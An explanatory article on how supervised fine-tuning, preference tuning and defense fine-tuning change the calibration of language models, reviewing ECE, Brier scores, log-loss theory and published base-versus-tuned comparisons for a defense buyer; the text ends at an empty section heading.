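# How preference tuning and defense fine-tuning change the calibration of commercial language models

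## Calibration and the stages of model training

Calibration is the match between how confident a forecaster is and how often the forecaster is right. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also assign probabilities to what they write, so their calibration can be tested the same way.

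Suppose an intelligence analyst asks a language model whether the vehicles in a field report belong to a particular brigade, and it answers "yes, 90% sure". If the model is calibrated, about nine in ten of its answers at that level are right, and the analyst can plan for about one in ten being wrong. But defense organizations mostly buy models that a developer has already trained further to follow instructions and give answers people like, and some buyers then train the model again on military text. The buyer wants to know whether these later rounds of training have changed how often a "90% sure" answer is right. To find out, the buyer needs a way to measure calibration and some idea of what each round of training does.

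### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the correct answer and $\hat{P}$ the model's confidence. Of 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. If fewer are right the model is overconfident, and if more are right it is underconfident.

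No finite test can check this condition at every value of $p$, so researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are correct. A reliability diagram plots this comparison, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's curve lies on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's curve falls below it. The plot does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a large dip may come from only a few questions.

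The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $n$ is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and mean confidence. For example, a model gives 60 of its 100 answers at 0.9 confidence and gets 42 of them (70%) right. It gives the other 40 at 0.6 confidence and gets 24 (60%) right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

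A simpler measure is the overconfidence gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy over the whole set. In the example it is 0.78 − 0.66 = 0.12, the same as the ECE, but only because neither bin is underconfident. If the model had got 32 of the 40 less confident answers right, the gap would have fallen to 0.04 and the ECE would have risen to 0.20, because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel in the gap but not in the ECE.

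ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Guo and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width, while *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, uses 10 bins with the same number of answers in each. ECEs from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable, and comparing models within a single study is safer.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and a model that always gives 0.5 scores 0.25. The 100 answers above score 0.246. Relabeling every 0.9 as 0.7 would reduce the ECE to zero but the Brier score only to 0.222, because the two confidence levels would still barely separate right answers from wrong ones. Studies often report the Brier score alongside the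 ECE because it measures this discrimination as well as calibration.

Calibration and accuracy are separate properties. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) gives the limiting case of a model that assigns 25% probability to each of four options whatever the question. It is right 25% of the time, so its ECE is zero, but its answers are useless. A model can also be more accurate than another and worse calibrated. Guo and colleagues tested a 110-layer image classifier and a 5-layer design from the 1990s on the same pictures, and the newer network was more accurate but had an ECE of 16.5%, against 4.9% for the older one. A vendor's chart of rising test scores is therefore not evidence that calibration has improved or worsened.

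Temperature scaling is one way to improve calibration that takes little computation. It divides the model's raw output scores by a single number, fitted on questions with known answers, which makes the resulting probabilities flatter or sharper. The division never changes which answer ranks highest, so accuracy stays the same. In that 110-layer network, it cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

### Token confidence and stated confidence

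A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Token confidence is the probability that this output distribution assigns to the model's answer. It is easy to compute for a multiple-choice question. Xiao and colleagues divide the probability of the letter the model chose by the total probability of A, B, C and D.

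Calibration is harder to measure for free-form answers, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different tokens. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sample 50 answers to each question, group them by meaning, and use the largest group's share as the model's confidence.

Stated confidence is the number or phrase the model writes when someone asks how sure it is, such as the analyst's "90% sure". The model generates it like any other text, and nothing forces it to match the model's token probabilities. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model can be well calibrated on one signal and poorly calibrated on the other, and that only token probabilities are built into how the model works, though users mostly rely on what it writes. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large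 Language Models* (2026) reports that one direction in a model's internal activations carries well-calibrated information about whether the answer is accurate, while stated confidence lies along a different, almost perpendicular direction (a cosine similarity below 0.04).

Whether stated confidence or token confidence is better calibrated remains unsettled. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reviews earlier comparisons, one favoring stated confidence and another favoring token confidence, and adds that which ranks higher can change with the method of comparison even when the answers are identical. A finding about token confidence therefore does not automatically apply to the confidence figure on the analyst's screen.

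### What each stage of training rewards

Commercial developers seldom publish their full training recipes. The openly documented Olmo 3 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, give a usable picture of the order of the training stages. The technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), lists base model training, followed by supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and then reinforcement learning.

In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict each token in a very large collection of text from the tokens before it. Training minimizes log loss, a penalty that shrinks as the model puts more probability on the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but has not yet been trained to answer questions.

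In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the data changes to prompts paired with answers the model should reproduce. The Olmo 3 recipe, as *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces it, has 2.1 million such examples, including about 302,000 from a chat dataset and 311,000 reasoning problems with verifiable answers. The penalty is still log loss, so *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) treats an SFT run as a series of checkpoints (saved copies of the model) in which the log loss against a target distribution never rises from one checkpoint to the next.

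Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better answer marked. Olmo 3's preference tuning used about 150,000 pairs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and fits the language model directly to the pairs. Both methods train the model to favor the preferred answer, but the pairs don't record how likely that answer was to be true.

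Reinforcement learning on checkable answers uses problems, typically in mathematics or code, whose solutions a program can verify. The model generates attempts, and training makes the successful ones more probable. In the simplest version, the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, so a correct answer earns the same reward whether the model gave it a probability of 40% or 95%. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), the Olmo 3 developers removed prompts that the model already solved too often, because it had little left to learn from them.

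These stages are less distinct in real pipelines. Both Olmo 3 variants, one for following instructions and one for extended reasoning, share a round of SFT on worked reasoning before they branch, and *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* counts that round as part of the "shared base". A checkpoint called "base" may therefore already be fine-tuned, and anyone comparing a base model with its tuned descendant has to check for this.

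Defense fine-tuning, where it happens, usually comes last. The term describes the subject matter but not the training objective, which may be continued pretraining (more next-token prediction) on doctrine manuals, SFT on questions and answers written by officers, or preference tuning on analysts' choices between draft assessments. A buyer who hears only that a model "was fine-tuned for defense" cannot tell which objective last shaped its probabilities. The starting point also matters. Xiao and colleagues study fine-tuning that begins from a preference-tuned model because, in many practical cases, the earlier checkpoints are not available.

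### Why log loss favors honest probabilities

Log loss charges the model the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Say that after some phrase the word "north" follows 70% of the time and "south" the other 30%. A model that puts probability $q$ on "north" pays, on average,

$$-0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln(1-q).$$

The expected loss is 0.76 at $q = 0.9$, 0.69 at $q = 0.5$, and 0.61 at its minimum, $q = 0.7$. Exaggeration raises the expected loss because the occasional "south" then adds so much to it. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) describes a loss with this property as proper, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability. The squared error behind the Brier score is also proper.

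A model that fully minimized log loss would be calibrated, but no model learns the true probabilities of all text. Błasiok and colleagues show that calibration requires much less. With a strictly proper loss such as log loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabeling of its probabilities would lower its expected loss. If a model is right only 60% of the time when it gives 70%, changing every such 70% to 60% would reduce the loss, and a large network has probably learned such an easy correction after long training.

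Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a short version of the argument for text as a whole. They multiply the probability of every text the model rates above some threshold by a factor $s$, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to one. At $s = 1$, the size of the loss's slope equals the gap between the total probability the model gives these texts and their share of the training text. If the gap is not zero, some small rescaling would lower the loss, so training has not reached even a local minimum. The test is weak, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, because it uses a single threshold and a model that gave every text the same probability would pass.

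Calibration over meanings, rather than tokens, requires more of a model. To lower its confidence in "Paris" from 70% to 60%, it has to make every wording of that answer less likely, starting with the first token. It must therefore compute the distribution of its answers from the question alone. Nakkiran and colleagues conclude that base models should be calibrated on short answers, but that calibration can fail when a model reasons step by step and its final answer can't be predicted at the start. They fully prove that calibration is equivalent to the absence of a beneficial relabeling, but have only weaker results for the other steps in the argument.

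The experiments fit the prediction well. Across more than 650 runs on base and tuned models, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Base models became underconfident when they reasoned before answering mathematics problems. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but it often appeared in only a weak plurality of the 50 samples.

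A base model is probably calibrated, but minimizing log loss does not guarantee it. Błasiok and colleagues construct a simple dataset on which logistic regression, a standard statistical model, minimizes log loss but is badly miscalibrated because it cannot represent the correction it needs. The argument also concerns loss on new data, and a model can keep improving on its training set after it stops improving on new data. Guo and colleagues saw this in an image classifier whose log loss on test images got worse while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%. Pretraining on an enormous corpus mostly avoids this problem, but training repeatedly on a small set of doctrine questions might not, though that is an extrapolation from image classifiers.

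Question format also affects calibration. Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, but noticeably worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options. Calibration also improved with size in their models, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues saw no such trend and found good calibration even at a billion parameters or fewer. This disagreement may be because Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence by sampling and always put five worked examples in the prompt.

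The choice of questions is probably the more serious limit for a defense buyer. A model's calibration depends on the questions it is asked, and Nakkiran and colleagues have to assume that each test set resembles a reasonably large part of the pretraining text. That assumption is plausible for the trivia, factual questions and mathematics they tested, and it may hold for published doctrine. It is much less plausible for judgments about classified reporting that no public corpus contains.

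The argument also applies only to log-loss training, which includes pretraining and SFT. Nakkiran and colleagues say that it gives no reason to expect calibration after RLHF, DPO or reinforcement learning on checkable answers, but does not rule it out.

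## Measured differences between base and preference-tuned models

Tuned models are usually worse calibrated than their base models. Several developers of open models have released both versions, so researchers can compare them on the same questions. In three recent studies of models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the tuned version was worse calibrated in every pair. The size of the difference depends on the model, the test and the prompt, and some of the largest published figures are less reliable than they appear.

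### Early results

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested a model that had been trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. Its calibration looked very poor on three evaluations, but temperature scaling with the same temperature of 2.5 for all three largely fixed the problem. On a four-option question, that temperature turns probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% into about 68%, 11%, 11% and 11%. The result suggests that RLHF had exaggerated the model's probabilities without destroying the information in them.

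Kadavath and colleagues called this a quick experiment and published calibration curves for it, but no ECE. They also warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might damage calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix. Later results are mixed. Xiao and colleagues fitted temperatures to four tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. This lowered the models' ECE on a mixture of multiple-choice tests from between 0.14 and 0.20 to between 0.06 and 0.11, though the remaining error is still noticeable.

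In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 became less calibrated after RLHF. Xiao and colleagues treat that report as the first observation of the problem, although Kadavath and colleagues had seen it in their own model a year earlier. Zhu and colleagues looked for the cause, also in 2023, and found that the main drivers were instruction tuning and synthetic training data, according to Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense's *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026). This was an early sign that preference tuning might not be the only training stage that harms calibration.

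### Multiple-choice tests of open models

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) compared official base and tuned releases of Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. Its main test was MMLU-Pro, which has questions from 14 fields with ten answer options each. The models saw five worked examples before each question.

| Model | Base accuracy | Tuned accuracy | Base ECE | Tuned ECE |
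|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 11.2% | 14.2% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9% | 29.8% | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4% | 39.8% | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4% | 47.8% | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.7% | 28.1% | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.1% | 32.8% | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6% | 43.1% | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.7% | 37.7% | 0.06 | 0.19 |

Tuning changed accuracy by at most three percentage points in the Gemma and Qwen pairs, so almost all of the extra calibration error came from higher confidence. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Hu and colleagues found that the Gemma models' mean confidence rose from about 40% to over 90% after tuning. The 27-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GPQA barely changed (35.0% before, 36.2% after), but its ECE rose from 0.07 to 0.59.

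A model that gives every answer 100% confidence has an ECE equal to its error rate, because the gap between its confidence and accuracy is the share of answers it gets wrong. The tuned Gemma-3-27B behaves almost like such a model, with an error rate of 52% on MMLU-Pro and an ECE of 0.48. The tuned Llama has a higher error rate, 62%, but an ECE of only 0.19. Something in Meta's tuning or base model preserved much more of the uncertainty.

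Hu and colleagues describe the increase in ECE as an order of magnitude. That fits most of the Gemma models, but ECE rose only about sixfold in Qwen2.5-1.5B and threefold in Llama. The absolute difference is more informative than the ratio for deciding how far to trust an answer, because with a base ECE of 0.02, even a small increase produces a large ratio.

Tuning also raised Gemma-3-27B's score on a test of following explicit instructions, such as a minimum word count, from 20% to 81%, and its accuracy on hard competition mathematics from 25% to 63%. Few buyers would give up these gains for a lower ECE, but Hu and colleagues find that averaging the base and tuned weights recovers part of the calibration.

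In this comparison, "instruction tuning" means everything the developer did after pretraining. The official releases don't include checkpoints from each stage, so the table shows the combined effect of SFT, preference tuning and any later reinforcement learning. It can't show how much of the loss is due to preference tuning alone.

Another possible explanation is the prompt. Tuned models normally receive questions inside a chat template, which marks who wrote each message, and base models don't. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the effect of the prompt from that of tuning, using six pairs of base and tuned models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They tested the models on MMLU, an older four-option test covering 57 subjects. Each tuned model answered twice, once in its chat template and once with the same prompt as its base model.

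The base models had an average ECE of 0.06. With the same plain prompt, the tuned models averaged 0.19, and the chat template raised this to 0.22. About five-sixths of the increase therefore came from tuning rather than the template. Although calibration worsened, accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points without the template and a further 1.1 with it.

Larger models had lower ECE in this study. In the chat template, Gemma 3's ECE fell from 0.42 at 4 billion parameters to 0.25 at 27 billion, Qwen3's from 0.24 at 4 billion to 0.14 at 30 billion, and Llama 3.1's from 0.17 at 8 billion to 0.11 at 70 billion. But larger models also make fewer mistakes, which lowers ECE even for a model that is always certain. Gemma's error rates at the two sizes were 42% and 26%, almost the same as its ECEs, so the larger Gemma was about as overconfident as it could have been, and its ECE was lower only because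 it made fewer mistakes. Llama's ECE was a little over half its error rate at both sizes.

This comparison assumes that the ECE covers only the answer the model chose. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe scoring all four options, but their figures don't fit that description. A model that was always certain and wrong 42% of the time would get a Brier score of about 0.21 over all four options and 0.42 over its chosen answers. They report 0.416 for the smaller Gemma, which is close to the second of these scores.

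### Confident errors on factual questions

Unlike a multiple-choice test, an analyst's question usually doesn't come with a short list that contains the right answer. The mistakes that matter most are the ones made with high confidence, since nobody is likely to check them. In the preprint *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted such mistakes on 22,267 factual questions that the models had to answer in their own words. The questions came from TriviaQA, a trivia collection, and PopQA, which covers many obscure people and works.

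In the main results, tuned models made 10 to 35 times as many errors as base models at a confidence of 95% or more. Tuned models also gave more correct answers with high confidence, so the last two columns below show confident errors as a share of all confident answers.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, tuned | Share of confident answers wrong, base | Share of confident answers wrong, tuned |
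|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 3.7% | 23.5% |

The tuned models gave two to four times as many confident answers as the base models, and those answers were three to ten times as likely to be wrong. The higher error rate is what matters to someone who accepts every answer above 95% confidence. About 1 in 40 to 1 in 25 of the accepted answers would be wrong with the base models, compared with 1 in 10 to 1 in 4 with the tuned models.

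The errors appear to be real. Two annotators checked 500 of them without knowing which model had written each one and confirmed 493 as factual mistakes. The other seven were mostly alternative names or places described at a different level of detail.

However, Huang and colleagues use an unusual measure of confidence, the geometric mean of the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer. A three-token answer reaches 0.95 when its joint probability is only 0.86, so even a perfectly calibrated model could be wrong more than 5% of the time just above the threshold. The problem grows with answer length. If a model gives the decisive token a 50% chance and then adds 13 tokens that are practically certain, the geometric mean is still about 0.95. Comparisons between models that write answers of different lengths are therefore unreliable.

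#### The prompt control

In the main comparison, the base models received an instruction and two worked examples, while the tuned models received a chat template without examples. To test how much this difference mattered, Huang and colleagues also gave three tuned models a prompt with only the question and a cue to answer.

| Model | Base, with examples | Tuned, chat template | Tuned, bare prompt |
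|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Removing the template cut the number of confident errors by 47% to 83%, but the tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many as the base models. Huang and colleagues conclude that the changed weights account for most of the overconfidence. Their error counts don't really support this, since without the template 51% of the increase over the base model remains for Mistral, 34% for Qwen and only 15% for Llama. Ratios support the conclusion better, because even without the template Llama makes six times as many confident errors as its base model.

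The control is also imperfect because the bare prompt, which Huang and colleagues describe as identical to the base models' prompt, leaves out the instruction and both worked examples. Kadavath and colleagues found that worked examples improved the calibration of their base models, so omitting them may have made the tuned models look worse. Without the instruction to give only a name, a model may also write longer answers, which can raise or lower the geometric mean. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues avoided this problem by giving both versions of each model the same prompt, and they attribute much more of the loss in calibration to the weights. The answer formats may explain part of the difference, since a chat template can't change the wording of a single-letter answer.

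#### Conflicting counts

The two tables also give different counts of confident errors for the models they share. Base Mistral-7B makes 97 in the first table and 63 in the second, and its tuned version makes 1,366 and 1,630. For Qwen3-8B, the base count rises from 50 to 92 while the tuned count falls from 1,768 to 924, which reduces the largest increase in the main results from 35-fold to tenfold. The counts should match, because both tables supposedly cover the same 22,267 questions and the models answered without random sampling.

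In the main results, the tuned models are also less accurate than the base models, with Mistral falling from 52.3% to 41.6%. But in the appendix's breakdown by question set, whose counts match the prompt control, the tuned models are more accurate. Mistral rises from 28.5% to 38.2% on PopQA and from 45.1% to 59.6% on TriviaQA. This discrepancy affects both the size of the effect and its interpretation. If tuning or the chat prompt did lower accuracy, some of the miscalibration in the main results comes from lost knowledge rather than added confidence. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell by almost 10 points, and the tuned model's ECE was 0.26.

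The tuned Qwen3-8B gets 8.1% of its confident answers wrong in the appendix figures and 25.6% in the main results. For the tuned Mistral, the shares are 15.4% and 24.8%. The base models get about 1% wrong in both sets of figures. Tuned models therefore make many more confident errors in both, but the range of "10 to 35 times" is not a settled measurement.

#### Differences between training stages

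Huang and colleagues also tested the Tülu 3 models, an openly documented series built on Llama-3.1-8B. The public checkpoints after each training stage make it possible to see which stage introduced the confident errors. Answers stayed around three tokens long at every stage, which removes most of the length problem.

| Checkpoint | Confident errors | Share of confident answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
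| Base | 63 | 4% |
| After SFT | 258 | 8% |
| After DPO | 621 | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 852 | 13% |

DPO, the preference-tuning stage, added 363 errors, reinforcement learning on checkable answers added 231, and SFT added 195. Preference tuning therefore accounts for less than half of the total increase in this series. The probabilities for the first token of the answer also became more concentrated at every stage, which supports the same pattern with a measure that does not depend on answer length.

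In a second series, from Mistral-7B to the chat model Zephyr, answer length badly distorted the measure. Confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after SFT, then rose to 655 after DPO. They fell after SFT because the model had started to answer in full sentences, where ordinary words such as "the" and "official" have several plausible alternatives and pull the mean below 0.95. When Huang and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.80, the SFT checkpoint made slightly more confident errors than the base model (1,473 against 1,341). After DPO the answers were about 30 to 40 tokens long, so the 655 is hard to compare with either of the earlier counts.

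#### Whether the models still separate right from wrong

Kadavath and colleagues' temperature result suggested that tuning had exaggerated the model's probabilities but left the underlying information intact. Huang and colleagues got less encouraging results with semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers to a question disagree in meaning. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Semantic entropy reached 0.78 on base models and 0.51 on tuned ones. The tuned models tended to repeat themselves, and 68% of Mistral's confident errors persisted under repeated sampling.

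The tuned models' token probabilities still contain some information about which answers are wrong. Among answers above the 95% threshold, the spread of probability over the first token's alternatives predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.69 for the tuned Mistral and 0.73 for the tuned Qwen3. That is well above chance but too weak to identify most of the errors. Temperature scaling could make these models' average confidence more realistic, but it wouldn't help a user decide which of the confident answers to doubt.

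### Why results for Llama-3.1-8B differ

Xiao and colleagues left the official Llama-3.1-8B out of their main experiments because it showed "decent calibration performance" in their tests. This seems to conflict with the other studies, which all find the tuned version overconfident. Setting the model's expected calibration error (ECE) beside its error rate, which the ECE would equal if the model were always certain, makes the results easier to compare.

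| Test | Type of answer | Error rate | ECE | ECE as a share of error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, plain prompt | One of 4 letters | 31% | 0.12 | 38% |
| MMLU, chat template | One of 4 letters | 31% | 0.17 | 54% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Multiple choice, reasoning | 49% | 0.20 | 40% |
| MMLU-Pro | One of 10 letters | 62% | 0.19 | 31% |
| PopQA and TriviaQA | Free text | 54% | 0.26 | 48% |
| GPQA | Multiple choice, graduate science | 71% | 0.32 | 45% |

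The MMLU rows are from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, the factual questions from Huang and colleagues, and the other three from Hu and colleagues. The highest ECE is almost three times the lowest, but the last column varies much less. Much of the spread arises because the model gets more questions wrong on harder tests. The measures also differ. Huang and colleagues average over every token of a free-text answer, and the appendix to their preprint gives this model a considerably higher ECE, 0.39 on PopQA and 0.34 on TriviaQA.

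Xiao and colleagues used comparatively easy questions with four options, and counted only the probability that fell on the letters A to D. On one of their tests, the school science set ARC-Challenge, the Tülu version of Llama-3.1-8B was right 78% of the time. If the official model was about as accurate and followed the pattern in the table, its ECE would have been roughly 0.07 to 0.12, which might seem decent. But the same estimate for their harder mixture of questions is 0.12 to 0.20, and they describe other models in that range as poorly calibrated.

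A simpler explanation is that Xiao and colleagues tested the base model. They give no ECE for the official Llama and say it is unclear which stage of training that release represents. The base model's ECE is between 0.02 and 0.07 in all the other studies, so if Xiao and colleagues used that version, the studies do not disagree.

A single expected calibration error (ECE) from a vendor means little without knowing how hard the test was. The same tuned model looks tolerably calibrated on MMLU and badly calibrated on GPQA. A defense buyer whose questions are hard for the model should expect an ECE closer to the GPQA figure, although none of these studies measured calibration on intelligence questions.

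### Stated confidence after tuning

All the results so far concern token confidence. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) found that the confidence instruction-tuned models state in their answers was better calibrated than their token probabilities. If so, an analyst could avoid the damage from tuning by asking the model how sure it is. But Xiong and colleagues reported in 2024 that stated confidence also tends to be too high, possibly because models imitate the way people talk about certainty.

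Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested this with the same six pairs of models. They showed each model an MMLU question with one of its four options as the proposed answer, asked how likely that answer was to be correct, and repeated this for the other three. The models responded with a percentage or with one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". The researchers also recorded P(True), the probability that a model assigns to the token "true" when asked whether the proposed answer is correct.

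| Measure | Average ECE, base | Average ECE, tuned with chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Phrase | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.29 |

Tuning made all three measures worse in all six models. The chat template by itself had no consistent effect. For percentages, it improved the tuned Llama 3.1 8B's score from 0.65 to 0.51 but worsened the 70B version's from 0.21 to 0.41.

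These ECEs are much higher than the token-confidence figures on the same questions, but the two sets aren't comparable because here the models judged every option, and three out of four are wrong. A model that answered "100%" each time would have an ECE of 0.75. The tuned Gemma 3 4B scored 0.71, so it must have endorsed nearly every option. An analyst would usually ask only about the answer the model had chosen, which is more often right, so the error would probably be smaller.

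The results also don't directly contradict those of Tian and colleagues, who compared two kinds of confidence within a tuned model, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the same kind before and after tuning. A tuned model's stated percentages could be better than its own token probabilities and still be worse than its base model's stated percentages. The newer test does show that tuning affects stated confidence, for these six models and this way of asking. The base models weren't good at stating their confidence, and the tuned ones were worse.

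The same study found that a model's confidence depends on who appears to have written the answer. Every model, on every measure, gave higher confidence to an answer placed in the assistant's message, as though the model had written it, than to the same answer placed in the user's message. The average difference was 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for percentages and 27 for phrases. ECE rose by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26, respectively.

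This effect varied widely between models. The tuned Qwen3 30B raised its stated confidence by 35 percentage points when the answer appeared to be its own, while Llama 3.1 70B raised its by less than 2. The question and answer were unchanged, so most of Qwen's increase can't reflect evidence about whether the answer was right. Asking "how sure are you?" in the same conversation as the answer, as analysts ordinarily do, is therefore the less favorable method for most of these models.

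### Closed commercial models

Outsiders can't compare the base and tuned versions of the closed models that many organizations buy, because the developers don't release the base versions. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 is direct evidence that one such model lost calibration in post-training, but it came from the developer and concerns a model from 2023. Outside researchers can measure how well a closed model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, but they can't tell how much of any calibration error came from tuning.

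The effect of tuning on newer closed models has to be inferred from open ones, and the largest model in these studies has 70 billion parameters. The loss of calibration appeared in every family and at every size, so it would be surprising if closed models had avoided it without deliberate effort. Their developers may have made that effort, and the gap between Gemma and Llama on the same test shows how much the result can depend on the developer. Greater accuracy will also lower a closed model's ECE on standard tests, even if the model is no better at recognizing its mistakes. A buyer therefore needs the error rate on the same questions to interpret a low ECE.

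## Why preference tuning raises confidence

Preference tuning moves a model toward the answers people like best. Its standard objective can turn a mild preference into near-certainty, even if the model learns nothing about the question. Three other causes can add to this effect: reward models that favor confident wording, tests that give no credit for "I don't know", and reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers.

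### The RLHF objective and its optimum

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective of RLHF as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ an answer, $r$ the reward model's score and $\pi$ the model in training. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before preference tuning, usually the SFT checkpoint. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. This trade-off has an exact solution:

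$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

In effect, training multiplies each answer's old probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to one.

Suppose the reference model gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the reward model scores the first one 0.2 higher, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Tuning raises the odds of the first answer from 1.5 to 1.5 × e² ≈ 11.1, a probability of about 92%. If the reference model was calibrated on questions like this one and the reward was unrelated to the truth, the first answer is still right 60% of the time, so the tuned model's overconfidence gap is 0.32.

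A reward difference of 0.2 is small. Developers usually train reward models under the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers the first answer with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)})$. A difference of 0.2 gives 55%, so a 55-to-45 split among the people judging the answers is enough to move the model from 60% to 92%.

Some increase in confidence could be justified if people tend to prefer true answers. The solution has the same form as Bayes's rule, with the reference probability as the prior and the exponential as the weight of new evidence. If a grader picks the true answer 55% of the time, one vote for the first answer justifies multiplying its odds by 0.55/0.45, or 1.22, which raises its probability from 60% to 65%. But the multiplier also depends on $\beta$, which the objective does not tie to how reliable the graders are. At $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier is 1.22 to the tenth power,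 as if ten independent graders had all voted for the first answer.

Removing the KL penalty raises confidence further. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the example of two answers that 51% and 49% of people prefer. A model that only maximizes the reward always gives the first. They also show that the KL penalty introduces its own bias, even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly, because the tuned model's probabilities still depend partly on the reference model's.

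Their alternative replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for spreading probability over several answers. At the optimum, the model gives each answer in proportion to the share of people who prefer it. In experiments with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, this reduced the mismatch between the tuned model and the reward model's preferences by 29% and 41%. The optimal model would give the first answer in the worked example 55% of the time because 55% of people prefer it, but the answer's chance of being true may be different, so a model that matches preferences can still be miscalibrated.

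The formula describes the end point of ideal training, which real runs don't reach. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) stresses that tuned models do not always concentrate on too few answers, and that on some datasets their outputs vary too much. The worked example shows how preference tuning can produce overconfidence, but the size of the effect in a particular model has to be measured.

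### What a temperature can undo

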